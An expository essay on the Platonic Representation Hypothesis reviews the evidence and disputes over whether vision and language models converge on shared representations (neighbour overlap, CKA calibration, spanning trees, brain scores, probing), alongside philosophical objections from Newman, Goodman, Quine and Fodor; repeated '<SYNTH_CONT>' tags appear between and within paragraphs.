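The models share 7 of the 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7. With *k* neighbours per item and *n* items, matching the items at random would give an average overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1). That is 0.5 here, and 0.7 is not far above that. With ten neighbours per item and about a thousand items, the chance level would be only 0.01. The measure ignores distances. For example, the mouse is 1 unit from the rabbit in one space and 2 in the other, but the rabbit is its nearest neighbour in both.

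Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of items into account. For each model, subtract the average position from every point, then take the dot product of each pair of items. This gives one table for each model, *A* and *B*, and

CKA = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all entries. CKA is 1 when one table is a constant multiple of the other, and for the two animal spaces it is 0.88. Its average over random matchings is the geometric mean of the two participation ratios, divided by *n* − 1. The animal spaces have ratios of about 1.5 and 1.4, so their chance level is 0.37. Spaces with a higher effective dimension therefore get a higher CKA by chance, whereas the chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on *k* and *n*.

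### The finding of 2024

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and measured the overlap. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with the language models.

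The overlap was modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reported an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2, a vision model trained on pictures without captions, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion weights. The two models shared between one and two neighbours in ten, about 14 times the chance level.

Huh and colleagues found the same pattern within vision. They compared 78 vision models on photographs of places, and the models that solved more tasks were more alike than the weaker ones. They also cite a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. One network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places, yet the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

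Two results in the 2024 paper already gave reason for caution. Agreement measured with CKA showed only a very weak trend. Vision models trained on pictures together with captions shared more neighbours with language models than other vision models did, but they lost some of this agreement after further training to classify pictures. So agreement depends on what a model was trained to do as well as on how good it is.

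### Comparing with shuffled captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the reported trend came from model size. They identified one effect of width and another of depth.

Width is the number of coordinates in a representation. Suppose two models represent each of 1,024 items with random noise in 1,024 coordinates. Their expected CKA is about 0.5, although they have nothing in common. With 8,192 coordinates, it is about 0.89. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance levels are lower, but they still rise with width. The models in this dispute have between 0.19 and 8 coordinates per item, and the more capable ones tend to be wider.

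Deeper models have more chances to score well by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. They do this because nobody knows in advance which layers should match. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

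Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They applied the same shuffle to every layer, found the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. The threshold is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with negative values set to zero. A CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

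They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. (A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, so it can be high even when the trend is as slight as the one reported in 2024.) For Procrustes distance, which rotates one cloud of points onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

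A version of CKA that counts only nearby points showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They treat the missing trend in CKA as a lack of evidence for wider convergence, not as proof against it.

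### Fifteen million candidates

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may give a picture the same neighbours because the set contains no closer matches. A photograph of a car will have other vehicles as neighbours in almost any sensible model. In a much larger set, a vision model may place the photograph nearest to cars taken from the same angle, while a language model may place its caption nearest to captions about the same make of car. The two sets of neighbours would then not overlap, even though both are reasonable.

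Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items but drew their neighbours from increasingly large collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in sets of one million and 15 million, so a larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate agreement.

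The overlap held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set. For 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to include a whole broad category. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration was in fact coarse agreement. Better language models tended to agree more with DINOv2, but this trend disappeared with ten neighbours out of a million candidates and returned when the number of neighbours was raised to 1%.

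They also checked whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. Agreement with DINOv2 did not keep rising among models that outperformed the best 2024 model on tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision model was fixed in these comparisons and may have limited the agreement, though agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

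The mismatch may be partly because captions leave things out. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Longer captions raised the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Language models agreed closely with one another on the fine arrangement of pictures within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across model families, and vision models also agreed with one another. Vision and language models agreed best when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns in each space. The correlation between their distances was then 0.75, and fell to 0.55 when the weaker patterns were included.

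So each kind of model has a consistent fine structure, and the two structures differ. This doesn't quite rule out missing information as the cause of the difference, because even a long caption written by Gemini may omit details that DINOv2 uses, such as an exact texture.

### Links without distances

Calibration had seemed to separate local agreement from global agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the local measure, neighbour overlap, depends only on which items are linked, whereas the global measure, CKA, also depends on how strongly they are related. Separating this difference from the local-global one required a global measure that ignores distances.

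They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that joins all *n* items with the shortest total length. With equal weights, the tree for the five animals has the links mouse–rabbit, wolf–lion, rabbit–cow and wolf–cow. Doubling the weight on size replaces the last two with lion–cow and rabbit–wolf. The trees share two of their four links, an overlap of 0.5.

On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration, the overlap between trees generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. concluded that agreement on links extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

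They then put both models on a common scale and gave each shared link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two models diverge. Under a lenient setting, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other keeps 91% of its weight. It keeps 39% under a setting ten times stricter and almost none under one a hundred times stricter.

| Strictness about length | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
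| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 10 times stricter | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 100 times stricter | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter rule would lower the scores, so the drop alone means little. The trend with model size also flattened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. Larger models agree more about which items belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about distances.

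### The reply of October 2026

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree largely because they test different forms of agreement. Some forms imply others. Two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, but models with the same neighbours can have very different distances. In Huh and colleagues' theory, idealised learners agree on every distance, while the evidence for the hypothesis concerns agreement on neighbours, which is a much weaker requirement.

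Their main objection is to how Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA. The calibration compares the highest real score with the highest score after shuffling, but these may come from different layers, because shuffled scores tend to be highest in the layers with the highest effective dimension. Suppose a large model matches a vision model best at a middle layer, with a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, but also has a late layer with a chance level of 0.25. A smaller model has a best score of 0.35 and a chance level of 0.10 throughout. If the threshold is the highest chance level, calibration gives the large model 0.20 and the smaller one 0.28, so the smaller one appears to agree more with the vision model. Calibrating the large model's middle layer alone would have given 0.33.

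Shi and colleagues measured how closely the ranking by CKA followed the ranking by size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Family | Range of sizes, in weights | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
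| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where raw CKA rose faster with size than the chance level did. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This is fair, but two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

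The standard procedure limits extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left this step out for the BLOOMZ family at middle depth, the CKA trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. This is a problem for both sides, because for at least one family, whether larger models agree more with vision models depends on a technical choice unrelated to the world.

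They also repeated the test with comparison sets that grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures. With ten neighbours, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Doubling the set cut the overlap by about a third for these pairs and by about 14% for pairs of vision models. It had almost no effect on pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting points. When the neighbours made up a fixed percentage of the set, the overlap was almost the same for ten neighbours as for 100.

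Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set. This corrects the impression that agreement vanishes as data accumulate, but it hardly contradicts Koepke and colleagues, who argued that models of different kinds disagree about which items are close neighbours.

The reply does more to weaken the result about trees. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the animal example, both shared links, mouse–rabbit and wolf–lion, join nearest neighbours. Across 136 pairs of real models, about 88% of the shared links did so, which means tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as nearest-neighbour overlap. The 88% is less surprising given that such links make up about 85% of each tree. The remaining links, which connect separate groups, matched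 more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger models shared more of them.

### Where the reply's own predictions failed

Shi and colleagues recorded many of their predictions in advance, and several were wrong. They expected calibration to weaken the trend in Pythia, but it barely did. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score. Instead, the trend reversed to −0.88, almost the same as before, so the order of the two steps can't fully explain the reversal in LLaMA-1.

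Other predictions concerned why separately trained models agree. A network can double its signal along one direction in a hidden layer and halve the weights applied to it without changing any output. The training data therefore can't determine the distances in that layer, but the training procedure can. In a simple linear network, separate runs with plain training never agreed on neighbours or distances, however many examples they had. Given enough examples, they agreed reliably when training penalised large weights or started from small ones. Saxe and colleagues' networks had shown a similar effect of small starting weights.

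The results matched predictions less well in more realistic networks trained on small pictures. Shi and colleagues predicted that runs without the penalty would not agree reliably on neighbours, but with 250,000 pictures all 96 pairs agreed. Their theory of contrastive learning implied that two learners with different versions of the contrastive objective would produce different distances but rank them all in the same order. This held in an idealised model with about 17 billion examples, but in the real networks, with 500,000 pictures, all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbours.

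The theory also fits large pretrained models poorly. If a vision model and a language model differed only by such a stretching of distances, a curve that never falls could convert one model's distances into the other's. But such a curve typically explained about 0.1% or less of the mismatch left by a straight line. The models differ in which items are closer, as well as in how much closer they are.

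### Whether shared attributes explain the agreement

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for why models agree on neighbours but not on distances. They propose that every good model represents an object as a sum of directions for its attributes, and that models agree on which objects have which attributes.

Suppose a tomato and a cherry are both red, round and edible, while a fire engine is red but neither round nor edible. If a model gives every attribute a vector of length one, at right angles to the others, the dot product of tomato and cherry is 3, and that of tomato and fire engine is 1. If a second model makes the vector for red twice as long, the dot products are 6 and 4. Both models rate the cherry as more similar to the tomato than the fire engine is, but the ratio between the dot products is 3 in the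 first model and 1.5 in the second.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders and found that the resulting features usually agreed better across models than the original representations did. The proposal predicts this, but applying the same procedure to every model might itself add some similarity. Subtracting each model's average representation and then scaling all vectors to the same length also increased agreement.

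They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree better on common words than on rare ones. The mismatch was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that occurs four times as often would have about half the mismatch. The error in an average shrinks the same way as the number of observations grows, so part of the disagreement between models may be noise that more data would remove.

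The proposal offers another explanation for the effect of width. A space with more coordinates has more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so attributes interfere less, and wider models could really agree more. If so, some of what calibration removes may be real agreement.

But two models could learn the same list of attributes either from objects themselves or from the way people describe them. Korchinski and colleagues derived similar linear structure from word co-occurrence.

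### Translating one space into another

If two spaces have the same shape, we should be able to convert one into the other. This is easiest when the positions of some items are known in both spaces. Huh and colleagues describe work by Moschella and colleagues in which part of a model trained on one language, such as English, worked with part of a model trained on another, such as French. The method describes each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, so the direction of the axes doesn't matter.

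Jha and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of translating between embedding spaces without matched examples. Koepke and colleagues cite this method as one based on cycle consistency, meaning that translating a point into the other space and back should return it to where it started. Any reversible transformation meets this requirement, so such methods also need the translated points to have the same distribution as the real points in the target space.

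Translating between two models' concept spaces by shape alone can work only if the cloud of points is irregular. If the months were twelve evenly spaced points on a circle in each model, there would be 24 ways to match the two circles that preserve every distance, counting rotations and reflections, so the shape wouldn't show which point was January. A successful translation would therefore depend on irregularities across the whole space, which would make it stronger evidence of a common shape than finding the same ring or tree in both models.

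The evidence for agreement is strongest among models that are already similar. Koepke and colleagues mention that a rotation, possibly with a reflection, can convert between the representations of independently trained models that handle both pictures and text. But they object that researchers have demonstrated translation and unpaired matching only in restricted settings, such as sets of pictures from 100 categories, and that the results do not extend to large, varied collections of pictures and text. Agreement on broad categories might be enough for success in those restricted settings.

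### Comparisons with brains

A human brain has a different design from a language model and learns from much more than text, so agreement between the two could be especially informative. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 functional MRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. In 22 of them, researchers recorded people's brain activity as they read, listened or watched, and had a language, speech or vision model process the same material. The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the model's representations. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is called the brain score.

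Some results fit the idea of convergence. Antonello and colleagues found that the scores rose by about the same amount with each doubling of model size. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised the scores by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

A larger model supplies more numbers to the formula, which can improve the fit even if the model has learned nothing useful. To control for this, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions, and looked only at the activity that the untrained models couldn't predict. The advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Width causes much the same problem for CKA.

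Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. If more data kept moving models towards the structure that brains use, the match should have kept improving. The review counts the evidence as a whole in favour of the Platonic hypothesis, but these two results support the more limited claim that language models contain much of the information needed to predict brain activity.

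A brain score is also a weaker test of agreement than neighbour overlap. Suppose a brain area responded only to an animal's size, while a model represented size and ferocity equally. The formula could use only size and predict the area's responses perfectly, even though the cow's nearest neighbour would be the lion in the brain area and the rabbit in the model.

### What the models share besides the world

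Vision and language models agree well above chance on which items belong to the same broad neighbourhood, about the nearest 1% of a collection, and this is the best-supported agreement between them. Models of the same kind agree on much finer distinctions. The evidence for agreement on distances, and for convergence of the whole space as models grow, is weak or disputed. Neighbour overlap clearly rose with ability among the models tested in 2024, but it has levelled off on several harder tests.

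Even the coarse agreement comes from models with much in common. The 12 language models in the test of 204 pairs belong to three families, including LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of it. The language models and the 17 vision models are all transformers. Some of the vision models learned from ImageNet labels, which come from WordNet, so words had already shaped how those models group pictures. The test items came from Wikipedia, a common source of training text for language models.

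Koepke and colleagues say one would expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers also attributed convergence to similar training data and objectives. The results are consistent with this, since agreement was most stable as the set grew among Pythia models trained on the same text with the same design, less stable between vision models, and least stable between vision and language models. However, the Platonic hypothesis predicts a similar order, because models of the same kind also receive more of the same information about the world.

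The contrastive networks provide better evidence that design matters. They were all trained on the same collection of pictures, but changing the training objective was enough to change which items were neighbours. So training on the same data doesn't guarantee agreement, and some of the agreement among popular models may be because their developers made similar choices.

Shared training files can't explain all the agreement between models. DINOv2 trained on images without captions and OpenLLaMA on text without pictures, yet they share many more neighbours than chance predicts. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they often write about the same combinations of things that they photograph. For example, flowers are likely to appear both in a picture of a bride and in a sentence about one. Some of the agreement could therefore come from what people tend to record together.

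## What a match of structure can and cannot prove

Even if models agreed perfectly, inferring the structure of the world from their structure would be a further step. The argument for this inference is that a model learns its concepts from data the world produced, so if the concepts form a ring, the things they stand for probably do too. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of inference long before neural networks existed, because human perception raises the same question.

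### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people directly know only their percepts, the experiences that outside things cause in them. He thought they could still infer a great deal about those things, because different percepts must have different causes. If someone hears notes of different pitches, the stimuli must form a series in some respect, although nobody can know what that respect is like in itself. On this view, people know the structure of the unperceived world and nothing else about it. Philosophers now call this position epistemic structural realism, and Votsis's *The Upward Path to Structural Realism* traces the first full account of it to Russell's book.

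Russell's principle also holds for neural networks. A trained network normally gives the same representation whenever it receives the same input, so two different representations must come from different inputs. But this shows only that the inputs differ, while Russell wanted to infer their whole arrangement.

The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that a claim about structure alone has almost no content. By his definition, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Suppose that among four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. Four dots joined in a ring have the same structure, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

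If we number twelve coins in any order and call each one "next to" the coin with the following number, and the twelfth "next to" the first, the coins have the same ring structure as the months. This relation is a list of 12 of the 66 possible pairs, and 19,958,400 different lists would make a ring. Other lists would arrange the same coins in a chain, a tree or a grid. The statement "there is a relation under which these things form a ring" is therefore true of any twelve things, and we learn from it only how many there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that this is damaging because knowledge of the external world should depend on observation, but here logic supplies everything except the number.

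Requiring the relation to be real, and not just a list of pairs, doesn't help. Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he showed that a real relation can easily replace a fictitious one. Suppose four events are named *a*, α, β and γ. The relation "named in letters of different alphabets" connects *a* to each of the others and connects no other pair. It is real, but we learn nothing about the events from it. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help either, because we can't compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect.

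Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, which he called causal proximity. It holds between two events that overlap or happen near each other in space and time. A claim about the world's structure under that relation has real content because it could be false. But our knowledge would then no longer be purely structural, and Russell would have to explain why this is the only exception.

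Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only how many objects there are, as Newman said. On the other, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are. This knowledge is far from trivial. It is like knowing that twelve coins on a table touch one another in a ring, without knowing which coin is where.

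Newman's objection doesn't undermine the findings that models agree, because those studies compare specific relations, the distances in each model, between items paired in advance. The pairing matters because any twelve names can form a ring in some order, but a random ring of the months has only one chance in 19,958,400 of following the calendar. A claim about the world can have as much content if someone names the relation, such as the time between one month and another. Without a named relation, the claim that models "capture the structure of reality" is the kind that Newman showed to be nearly empty.

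### Why similarity needs respects

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that similarity is empty until someone says in what respect two things are similar. If every property counts equally, any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. If he is right, it is not enough to name similarity as the relation that distance in a concept space is supposed to measure, without also naming the respect.

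Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out a more careful version of this result, which Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. Watanabe called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. The theorem assumes that "and", "or" and "not" can combine any properties into new ones, and that two properties count as one if anything with either must have the other.

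For example, in a world with only a mouse, a rabbit and a lion, a property can be true of any one of eight sets of animals.

| True of | Example |
| --- | --- |
| None | Is larger than itself |
| Mouse | Is a mouse |
| Rabbit | Is a rabbit |
| Lion | Is a lion |
| Mouse and rabbit | Is small |
| Mouse and lion | Is not a rabbit |
| Rabbit and lion | Is not a mouse |
| All three | Is an animal |

The mouse and the rabbit share two properties, "is small" and "is an animal". The mouse and the lion also share two, "is not a rabbit" and "is an animal". In every pair, each animal has two properties that the other lacks, so the pair always shares 2 of the 6 properties that at least one of them has. With *n* animals, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ properties, which is 8 of 32 for the five animals rated earlier.

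If a concept space counted every property equally, all its points would be the same distance apart, and a thousand concepts would have an effective dimension of 999. The same would happen to Saxe and colleagues' network if its training data included every possible property of the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose. The division between animals and plants would be no stronger than the one that puts the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose, so nothing would make the network learn it first. The simple hierarchy therefore depends on which properties the researchers listed. A language model is similarly restricted, because English has a word for birds but none for things that are either canaries or oaks.

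### Which properties count

Blumson shows that many ways of excluding the strange properties fail to solve the problem. If we keep every property that at least one thing has, the table above loses only its first row, and all pairs remain equally similar. If we keep only the most specific properties, each animal has one property and shares it with no other animal.

Blumson therefore prefers to weight the properties. If "is small" has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of 0.1, the shared proportion rises to 0.73 for the mouse and the rabbit and falls to 0.13 for the mouse and the lion. Blumson notes that Goodman regarded the weights as degrees of importance to people, while the philosopher David Lewis regarded them as degrees of objective naturalness. So whether concept spaces come from people or from the world depends on which of these the weights measure.

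*Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) discusses a related puzzle from Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but people expect the next ones to be green. Quine answered that green things form a kind, because any pair of green emeralds match more closely than a green emerald and a blue one, which could both be grue. He admitted that the notion of similarity has doubtful scientific standing. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of a single theorem.

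Quine also explained why people's sense of similarity might still be reliable. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he argues that insofar as this sense fits the regularities of nature well enough for useful predictions, natural selection presumably produced it. People replace this sense of similarity with better standards as they mature and as science develops. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, gives the example of Newton, who separated mass from weight although the senses hardly distinguish them.

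This reply gives people some reason to trust their sense of similarity where mistakes harmed their ancestors, but much less reason to trust it for film genres or chemical elements. A language model has no such ancestors, but it learns from what people write, so it can acquire their sense of similarity along with its limits.

Gärdenfors's theory describes concepts as regions in a space of "quality dimensions", such as temperature, weight and pitch. He proposes that the regions for natural properties are convex, meaning that anything between two members of a region also belongs to it. On the colour circle, red is convex but "red or green" is not, because yellow lies between them. The convexity requirement excludes many strange categories, but only after someone has specified the space. A category that covered red, purple and violet would be convex on the colour circle but not on a line of wavelengths,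 which has red and violet at opposite ends.

So we can't use convexity to determine whether a space matches the world. Blumson (2019), in *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism*, adds that we can't solve this problem by defining distance as the number of natural properties that two things don't share. With convexity, this definition makes every set of things natural and everything equally dissimilar to everything else. Gärdenfors had set the question aside in an earlier book, writing that realism "is thus put within brackets".

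He also reports Freyd's idea that concepts may fit a simple space of a few dimensions because people have to share what they know, and such concepts are easier to share. If so, finding that a set of word meanings has three dimensions might tell us more about communication than about the things the words describe, or even about how a brain would represent those things if it never had to communicate about them.

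Newman's demand for a causal relation is stricter than either of these replies. If the twelve coins hang on a closed loop of string, pulling one moves its neighbours first, and nobody can make that true by writing a list. A causal relation has consequences that an observer can check, and it limits which properties matter, which here include a coin's position on the loop but not its date.

### What data alone can recover

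A version of Newman's problem arises in machine learning. Suppose hidden factors, such as size and ferocity, produce the data through some function *f*, and a learner sees only the data. The factors are identifiable if every explanation that fits the data contains the same factors.

The basic negative theorem is that no amount of data can identify two or more continuous factors if they are independent and *f* can be any smooth, invertible function. For example, size and ferocity can each be measured on a scale that gives it a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the two are independent, the cloud of animals is then perfectly round. Turning each animal about the centre by an angle that depends only on its distance from the centre leaves the cloud unchanged. The new coordinates are therefore also independent and normal, but each of them mixes size with ferocity. A learner that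 used these coordinates, together with a function that first undoes the turning and then applies *f*, would predict exactly the same data.

The rule can even change which animals are neighbours. Two animals in the same direction from the centre, at distances of 2.0 and 2.1, start 0.1 apart. If the rule turns one of them 180 degrees further than the other, they end up 4.1 apart. Real networks favour simple functions and would probably not learn such a swirl. But since the data fit both versions, the network's bias towards simple functions would then determine the structure.

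Positive theorems add assumptions. In one simple case, the learner also sees a label for each animal, such as its habitat, and four things are true:

- *f* is smooth, invertible and the same in every habitat;
- within each habitat, size and ferocity are independent and normal, with variance 1;
- there are at least three habitats, and their average animals don't all lie on one line;
- the learner has unlimited data and learns the probabilities perfectly.

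Let habitats A, B and C have average sizes of 0, 2 and 1, and average ferocities of 0, 0 and 3. For an animal with data *x*, the formula for the normal distribution gives

log *p*(*x* | B) − log *p*(*x* | A) = 2 × size − 2

log *p*(*x* | C) − log *p*(*x* | A) = size + 3 × ferocity − 5

The function *f* cancels because it multiplies both probabilities in each line by the same factor. Each left-hand side is the difference between the animal's PMI values with two habitats, so the learner can calculate it from the data. The two differences determine size and ferocity up to a linear map and a shift. The learner can't separate size from ferocity because it doesn't know the habitats' averages.

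Recovering the factors requires a further assumption. Suppose there is another habitat where size and ferocity are still independent but have different variances. Size and ferocity are then the only pair of axes that is uncorrelated in both that habitat and habitat A, so the learner can recover them up to their order, direction and starting point.

The left-hand sides of the two equations exist for any data with suitable labels. Two perfect learners that represent each animal by these quantities will therefore agree, even if no factors like size and ferocity produced the data, so their agreement does not show that their representation reflects the world. Only the right-hand sides connect the quantities to size and ferocity, and they depend on assumptions about the animals and habitats. A linear map can also change which animals are neighbours. Doubling the weight on size, which is a linear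 map, moved the cow closer to the lion than to the mouse.

### What a representation is about

Even if the structures match and the relation is causal, it may still be unclear what the model's representations stand for. Landau and Keren raised this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2026, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a certain pattern of brain activity, but so do the light it reflects and the image on the retina. In poor light, a horse may cause the same activity, which leads to what Fodor called the disjunction problem. If the activity stands for whatever causes it, nothing makes it a representation of dogs rather than of "dogs, or horses in poor light", and it could never be mistaken.

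A common response is that a state stands for whatever it has the function of indicating. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan traced these functions to evolution, so language models would have none. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which a system can acquire functions by learning from success and failure. On his account, it also matters how the rest of the system uses the state. They conclude that alignment between models shows that they are organised similarly, but doesn't show what either model represents or that both represent a single reality.

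The objection holds against the stronger claim. Measures such as CKA use only the similarities between items, so the circle of months would give the same result whether it represented seasons, the names of months or patterns in English text. More agreement between models wouldn't show which of these it represents.

Researchers can test whether a model's structure matches the world before they know what the model's representations are about. They name a relation, such as distances between cities in the model matching distances on the ground, and check whether it holds. Scientists do the same with tree rings. The widths of a tree's rings may match the rainfall of past years, and scientists can use them to reconstruct that rainfall, although few people would say that the tree represents it.

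Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that much of the measured convergence disappears after calibration, and suggest that this makes the disjunction problem a practical one. But calibration only removes agreement due to chance, and the disjunction problem would remain even if two models agreed perfectly.

Their proposal to study what representations do is more useful. For example, Engels and colleagues intervened on the weekday circle and showed that other parts of the models use it to answer questions about days, which supports the view that the circle represents days of the week in that task. But next-word prediction rewards a model for matching text, so the function of some other representations may be to track how people write about the world, including where they are wrong.

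### When a match counts as evidence

A match supports the claim that the world has a structure only if the match would be less likely without it. If a match has a probability of 0.9 when the structure is in the world and 0.9 when the structure is only in people's descriptions, finding a match doesn't change the odds between those two explanations. If the probability is only 0.1 when the structure is just in people's descriptions, finding a match multiplies the odds that the structure is in the world by nine.

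Researchers need to specify which relation in the world the model should match before they look at the model, and they need to be able to measure that relation without relying on the judgements or texts that trained the model. They also need to decide in advance which item in the model corresponds to which item in the world. Otherwise they can search through relations and pairings until they find a match.

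The match should also be hard to produce in other ways. A smooth curve through ordered items doesn't meet this requirement, and even the circle of months doesn't, because the way people use the months' names is enough to produce it. The most informative relations are those where the world differs from people's descriptions of it, because the model can then match only one of them.

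## Tests against facts known independently

Researchers can check a model's concept space against facts established independently of the model, such as the locations of cities or the law that governs planetary orbits. A structure is decodable if a probe can read it out of the model's representations, used if changing it alters the output in the expected way, and transferable if the model can apply it to a problem outside its training. A structure can be decodable without being used or transferable.

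### Places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. The researchers gave the models thousands of names and trained linear probes to predict a location or date from the activity at the end of each name. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The table gives the scores for the largest model on names not used to train the probes.

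| Names | Number | Predicted quantity | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

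Larger models scored higher, and more flexible, nonlinear probes hardly improved the results. Even the best score allows large errors. For places whose latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an R² of 0.911 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 degrees, or 660 kilometres.

A probe can also produce a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. The probe could learn to match each country's direction to the coordinates of that country's centre. It would then place every French town at the centre of France, and the whole map would look roughly right, although all the geography came from the probe's training labels.

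Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on every country but one, then tested them on the missing country. For each place, they calculated the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probes usually got the country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location, because features for other regions, such as continents, could produce the same result.

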